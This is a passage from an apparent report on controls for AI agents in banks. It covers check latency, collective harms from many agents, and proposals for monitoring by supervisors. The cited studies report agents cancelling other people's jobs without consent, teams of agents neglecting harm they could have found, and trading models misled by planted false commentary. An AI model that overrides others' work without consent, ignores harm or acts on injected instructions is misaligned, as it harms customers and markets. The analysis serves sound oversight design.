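where λ is the number of requests per second. At 50 requests a second, T is 20 milliseconds. At 90 it is 100 milliseconds, and at 99 it is a full second. A bank should therefore test a policy engine at its busiest expected hour, with some capacity to spare.

### How delay adds up over 20 tool calls

Tallam estimates that an agent's action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, mostly because of the language model and the tools. At two seconds per step, an agent that makes 20 tool calls one after another takes 40 seconds without any checks. The table shows how much time each kind of check would add if it covered every call, or only two calls that have side effects.

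| Check | Time for each | Added by checking all 20 | Added by checking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy decision in the same program | 15 microseconds (measured) | 0.0003 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| Separate policy engine | 10 milliseconds (measured maximum) | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| New credential | 50 milliseconds (assumed, within Tallam's estimate) | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| Model-based check | 2 seconds (assumed equal to one step) | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
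| Human review | 33 seconds (measured median, no queue) | 11 minutes | 66 seconds |

The policy engine can check every call without a noticeable delay. A model-based check on every call would double the run time, but checking only the two calls with side effects would add just 10%. Human review of those two calls alone would more than double the run time.

Occasional slow checks also become more important in a long run. If 1% of checks are unusually slow, the chance that a run of 20 calls includes at least one is

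1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The engine that Joshi and colleagues built refuses an action if the check times out. If 1% of checks timed out, about 18% of runs would have at least one step refused only because a check timed out. If 0.1% did, about 2% of runs would. The software can retry the check before refusing the action, since repeating a permission check moves no money.

### Whether agents are slow enough for heavier checks

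If language models take seconds to respond, banks may seem to have plenty of time for thorough checks. Tallam's measurements support this up to a point, since the policy decision took less than a thousandth as long as even a fast agent's action. The argument is also convincing for the rent agent, because a customer who has already waited several seconds for an answer will hardly object to a few more while a second model checks for signs of fraud.

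An agent's slow decision can set off very fast software. An agent might spend ten seconds deciding to start a payroll, and an ordinary program then sends 10,000 payments. A check on the tool call covers only the decision to start. At Knight Capital, 212 orders led to 4 million trades, and the SEC found that the firm lacked adequate controls immediately before the orders reached the market. A bank likewise needs limits at the last point before the money leaves, and they have to be as fast as the payment program.

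Many slow agents together also create a fast stream of actions. If a bank runs 1,000 agents that each make a tool call every two seconds, its controls have to handle 500 calls a second. The average number of checks in progress is the number that arrive each second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, five would be in progress at once, which is easy to handle. If a model takes two seconds to check each call, 1,000 would be in progress, and the bank would need roughly as much computing capacity for checking as for the agents themselves. If a person takes 33 seconds to review each call, the bank would need 16,500 people working at the same time.

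Changing market prices can also limit how long a check may take. SAGE-Fin, the system of Tang and colleagues, needs a price that is still fresh when a live trade executes. If a price counts as fresh for one second and a model-based check takes two, the price will be too old when the check finishes, and repeating the whole check with a new price will fail the same way. The bank therefore has to do the slow checks first, then fetch the final price and apply only fast numerical limits to it.

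Faster models will also leave less time for checks. If an action takes 100 milliseconds, the lower end of Tallam's range, a two-second check would make each step 21 times as long. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real-time monitoring adds computing overhead, and that this overhead needs work before busy systems can use such monitoring.

Heavier checks therefore fit a single agent that makes occasional payments, especially if they cover only calls with side effects. They don't fit market orders, bulk payments or every call from a large group of agents.

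### The controls compared

In this table, "yes" in the last column assumes that the bank makes the action wait for the result.

| Control | Time taken | What it can decide | Typical error | Can it block before a side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on amount, price and rate | Microseconds if the totals are in memory | Whether numbers are within set bounds | The limit is too loose or leaves out some actions | Yes |
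| Permissions and rules on sequence | 5 to 15 microseconds in Tallam's test, under 10 milliseconds in that of Joshi and colleagues | Whether this agent may take this step now | Nobody wrote a rule for the harmful sequence | Yes |
| Recomputation of figures | Mostly the time to fetch the data | Whether a figure matches approved data and a formula | The data or definition is wrong | Yes |
| Model-based check | About one model call | Whether text or behaviour looks suspicious | Missed problems and false alarms | Yes, but often too slow for markets |
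| Human approval | Tens of seconds or more, plus any queue | Whether an unusual action makes sense | Approval without proper attention | Yes, if the action can wait |
| Real-time alert | Within five seconds under the EU trading rules | Whether activity looks abnormal | False alarms and late responses | No, only later actions |
| Kill function | Immediate once triggered, but someone may take minutes to trigger it | Nothing by itself | Late use, or stopping legitimate work | Only for actions still pending |

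### When approval and recomputation make sense

Human approval can't run at machine speed, so banks should keep it for actions that are rare or can wait, such as adding a new payee or releasing a credit memo. A bank can estimate whether a review is worth the delay by comparing the review's cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose one payment in 200 to new payees is fraudulent, the average payment is £10,000, and reviewers catch three quarters of the frauds. Each review then saves £37.50 on average, far more than a £5 review costs. For a £40 payment to a long-standing supplier, where perhaps one in 10,000 is fraudulent, a review would save less than a penny.

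When an action is frequent and can't wait, people can only set the limits in advance and decide the exceptions, as under the European trading rules.

Recomputing a figure is fast enough for most agents once the bank has fixed the inputs and the definition. For Company A's interest coverage, the slow work is entering the accounts and deciding which costs to exclude from earnings. Leaving that work until the agent is running slows the check. If one memo in 20 lacks an approved figure and an employee needs ten minutes to find it, the check takes an average of about 30 seconds per memo. That delay is acceptable for a credit memo, but a trading agent's software should reject an order whose inputs are missing.

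The inputs also have to be current. If the bank's stored copy shows last night's balance of £1,900 but the customer has since spent £900, a fast check against that copy will approve the £1,150 rent payment, which will overdraw the account. For payments, the software has to read the live balance, even if this takes longer.

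## Harm from several agents that each follow their rules

A bank's agents can together produce a result the bank prohibits, even when each agent has suitable permissions, limits and checks. Several lending agents may each stay within a fairness limit while the loan process as a whole exceeds it. If trading agents at 100 firms each place a modest sell order in the same minute, the combined orders may push the price down sharply.

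### How three acceptable filters add up

Suppose a bank uses three agents to process applications for personal loans, and an applicant has to pass all three. The bank is concerned about people with "thin files", meaning little credit history, who include many young people and recent immigrants. It requires each agent to pass thin-file applicants at no less than 90% of the rate for everyone else. Every agent complies:

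| Stage | Other applicants who pass | Thin-file applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 90% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Affordability | 80% | 73% | 0.91 |
| Fraud screen | 95% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Whole process | 68% | 52% | 0.76 |

Each rate is a share of the applicants who reached that stage, so multiplying the rates gives the overall approval rate. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the bank approves 521 with thin files and 684 without. If the two groups are equally creditworthy, about 163 people are denied a loan because of their short credit histories.

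Tighter limits on each agent could prevent this. To keep the whole process at 0.90, each of the three stages would need a ratio of about 0.966, the cube root of 0.90. But if another team added a fourth agent with the same ratio, the process would fall to 0.87. Someone therefore has to know how many agents there are and set all their limits together.

The agents' combined result can also matter legally. The UK's Consumer Duty concerns the outcomes customers get. US fair-lending law has traditionally covered the effects of a lender's practices as well as its intentions, although the OCC told its examiners in 2025 to stop examining for disparate impact.

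### The argument from Santander's researchers

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, of Santander's AI lab, argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) that banks miss this kind of harm because they check AI one component at a time. They call the problem "constitutional non-compositionality", meaning that a system can fail to comply even when all its parts comply.

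They prove the point with a counterexample. Each agent gives an applicant the score

score = μ − λs + ε

where μ is the estimate of creditworthiness, s is the uncertainty of that estimate, λ is the agent's caution and ε is random error. The agent approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Take a threshold of 0.45 and a caution of 0.3, ignore the random error, and suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. The one with a long credit history has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.51 and gets the loan. The one with a thin file has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.405 and is refused. The agent's check requires only that people with the same score get the same decision, so the agent passes it every time.

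The counterexample is valid, but it works even with a single agent, because the check never compares the two groups. A bank could find the problem by comparing that agent's approval rates for each group. The problem with the three filters is harder to find, because each agent has already passed such a comparison.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also simulated 200 credit agents serving two equally creditworthy groups. All the agents became more cautious in response to the same signal about loan losses. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 percentage points to 41, though no agent violated its own checks. The researchers then added a control that restricted a tenth of the agents and corrected for the excess whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. With this control, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

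These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate what would happen at a real bank, as the paper acknowledges. The agents were formulas rather than language models, and their rising caution was programmed in. The control also received exact measurements of the gap without delay. A bank would have to work with late data and uncertain information about who belongs to which group, and its interventions would lead to some lost business or bad loans.

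### The ARIA architecture

The same paper proposes an architecture called ARIA, which has six parts. In the lending example, they might work like this:

1. Policy: the bank sets a limit for the whole process, such as an approval ratio of at least 0.90, and names the person responsible for it.
2. Population monitoring: software compares the combined decisions of all the agents with the pattern the bank expects.
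3. Bounded authority: the bank separates what an agent is able to do from what it may do at the moment. The fraud agent might have authority to refuse applicants, or only to refer them to a person.
4. Containment: if the ratio falls below the limit, software reduces the agents' authority, so that a credit officer has to confirm refusals.
5. Policy learning: staff turn the incident into a proposed rule change and test it on old cases before adopting it.
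6. Human competence: credit officers regularly practise judging cases themselves, so that they can still tell when an agent is wrong.

Most of these controls resemble those for single agents. The useful additions are the limit on the combined result and the monitoring that supports it. Containment is harder because all three agents are within their own limits, and the bank still has to choose which one to restrict.

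ARIA's monitoring uses M₂ = 1 − D, where D is MI9's measure of drift. In a second simulation, M₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the drift so that permitted actions shifted for 70 steps first, which gave M₂ a head start. M₂ could also miss the lending problem. If the bank tracks only the overall split between approvals and refusals, M₂ doesn't change when the agents approve ten more people from one group and ten fewer from the other.

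Permissions can also be harmful in combination. Suppose one agent may read customers' records, another may email outsiders, and both can use the same notes file. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they allow customer data to leave the bank.

### Problems that no agent treats as its job

One of the lending agents might come across evidence of unequal treatment and do nothing, because its task is only to check documents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of behaviour in tests on software development. A single agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight coders) was asked to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The data provided made it impossible to meet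 both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A bank therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's general ability or from a test on a different task.

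The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover the harm, and to try to fix it after discovering it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task much less clearly. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

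Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and reviews by other agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one coder became responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results. In a bank, such broad permission would conflict with the principle of least privilege. A safer version would let the agent responsible for safety halt the process and call a person, but not alter the other agents' work.

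### Agents that share a limited resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%, and separate agents that could not achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent.

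Payment agents for several departments that share a daily limit could have the same problem. A policy engine can keep their total below the limit, but this doesn't ensure that urgent payments go first. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size.

In another setting, agents made group bookings and food orders where one person had asked for something specific, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but often ordered before the message reached its context. The researchers reran failed cases with a guard that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order then met the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when rerun without the guard. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

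Instructions were enough in a third setting, a fully booked clinic. Clearer rules on urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A bank would have to test its agents to find out whether they lack a clear rule, a person in charge or an enforced check.

Another experiment suggests that identical agents sometimes do badly because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt raised the average number of jobs completed from 5.04 to 7.25 with a Gemini model. Giving all nine agents the same number did not reliably help, and Claude Haiku made the same choice whatever the numbers.

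Neither the study by Srinivasan and colleagues nor the one by Paliskara and colleagues took place in a financial firm. Both compare teams of agents to a single agent that has all the information. A bank may be unable to use such an agent if it has to keep customers' or departments' data separate.

### When trading agents react alike

Similar behaviour is more dangerous in a market, because no single firm controls all the agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how agents built on similar models could buy an asset at the same time and later sell it together when its price falls to the level set in their stop-loss orders. If 100 firms' agents each sell £200,000 of a share, every order may be within its firm's limits on price and size, but £20 million of sales reach the market at once. The survey presents such simultaneous trading as a plausible risk, not something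 researchers have observed.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, provide some experimental evidence. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between the price and the asset's true value didn't explain. If N traders each have variance σ² in this part, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

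(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even a very large number of traders would remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using several suppliers may therefore protect a market less than expected. This evidence is only suggestive, because all 21 pairs in the analysis came from the same seven models.

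Similar behaviour can help when the shared information is right. In a simulated market for one asset, prices followed the true value more closely as Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models. They then gave every model the same false commentary, which said the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and instructed the models to trade on a lower value. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all the traders were random. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction.

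In this severe test, the random traders ignored all news, so nobody could mislead them, and no better-informed investor was present to profit from the wrong price. Real exchanges can also halt trading when prices move too far. These circuit breakers apply to the whole market whatever the cause, but only after prices have moved.

A second model may also add little independent opinion. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of prediction markets in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Under the usual formula for N forecasters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), this implies an average correlation ρ of about 0.68.

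### Supervisors' own agents

A supervisor might be able to observe the whole market even if no firm can. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of control. The first sits beside each model and can intervene within milliseconds, and the second combines information across a firm. In the third, supervisors run their own agents, which search anonymised, aggregated data from many firms, along with public market data, for collusion, common dependencies or coordinated attacks. Independent auditors provide the fourth.

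The paper's example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel in order to move the price. Each firm's cancelled orders might look normal, but the combined data could still contain a pattern. The paper shows where existing detection methods would fit in the framework, but doesn't test it.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the UK's FCA use AI to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time, with people still making the decisions. If an update to a widely used model causes harm, each firm may notice only a slight change. According to the National Law Review (2026), the FCA now says it intends to become an "agentic regulator", and one of its agents will supervise around 9,000 smaller firms that report wholesale market transactions. Transaction data can reveal similar trades but may not show that the same language model produced them.

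Confidentiality is a serious objection, because removing a large bank's name may not hide its identity if only one bank trades on that scale. Kurshan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, and secure multiparty computation, which lets firms calculate a total without revealing their own figures. But noise can hide a small problem, and the supervisor can't tell from a total which firm to call. The supervisor would need a legal and technical way to identify firms once it had good grounds to do so.

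The cost could also be high. Mills notes that firms would have to supply more structured data, and that smaller firms may need simpler systems and more time. Kurshan and colleagues do not estimate the cost.

The supervisor's agents may also share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor, since false news that misleads trading agents could also mislead a supervisor's language model. Kurshan and colleagues recommend a mix of suppliers and designs, including simple rules. The findings on correlation suggest that the simple rules matter more than the choice of supplier. For example, a rule that counts how many firms sold the same share within a minute doesn't need a language model.

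The proposal also lets supervisors send compulsory updates to firms' controls. A wrong threshold in an update could block legitimate business at every firm at once, so a supervisor should try each update on a few firms first.

### The data needed to detect combined effects

A rule on one agent's path can't detect these effects because it examines only one run. Refusing a particular thin-file applicant may be correct, and the run doesn't show how many others the bank has refused. The path policies of Kaptein and colleagues can use information shared across a firm's agents, so a policy engine could keep a running approval ratio. But the ratio wouldn't show which refusal was wrong, and the engine would have no data on other firms' trades.

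| Effect | What the firm needs | What a supervisor needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | One identifier for each applicant across all stages, each agent's decision, and the applicant's group | Comparable approval rates from other lenders |
| Neglected problems | Warnings that agents ignored, messages they had not read, and a named owner of the overall result | Reports of near-misses |
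| Similar trades | The time of each order, and the model version and information behind it | The same data from many firms, with a way to tell which ones share a model or news source |

Some of this is hard to get. US lenders generally may not ask about race on most consumer loan applications, so they have to estimate it from other information. A bank learns whether its approved borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

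Detecting unequal treatment also takes time that faster software can't shorten, because the bank has to receive enough applications first. The gap between 68% and 52% could plausibly be due to chance after 50 applicants from each group, but this would be very unlikely after 1,000 from each.
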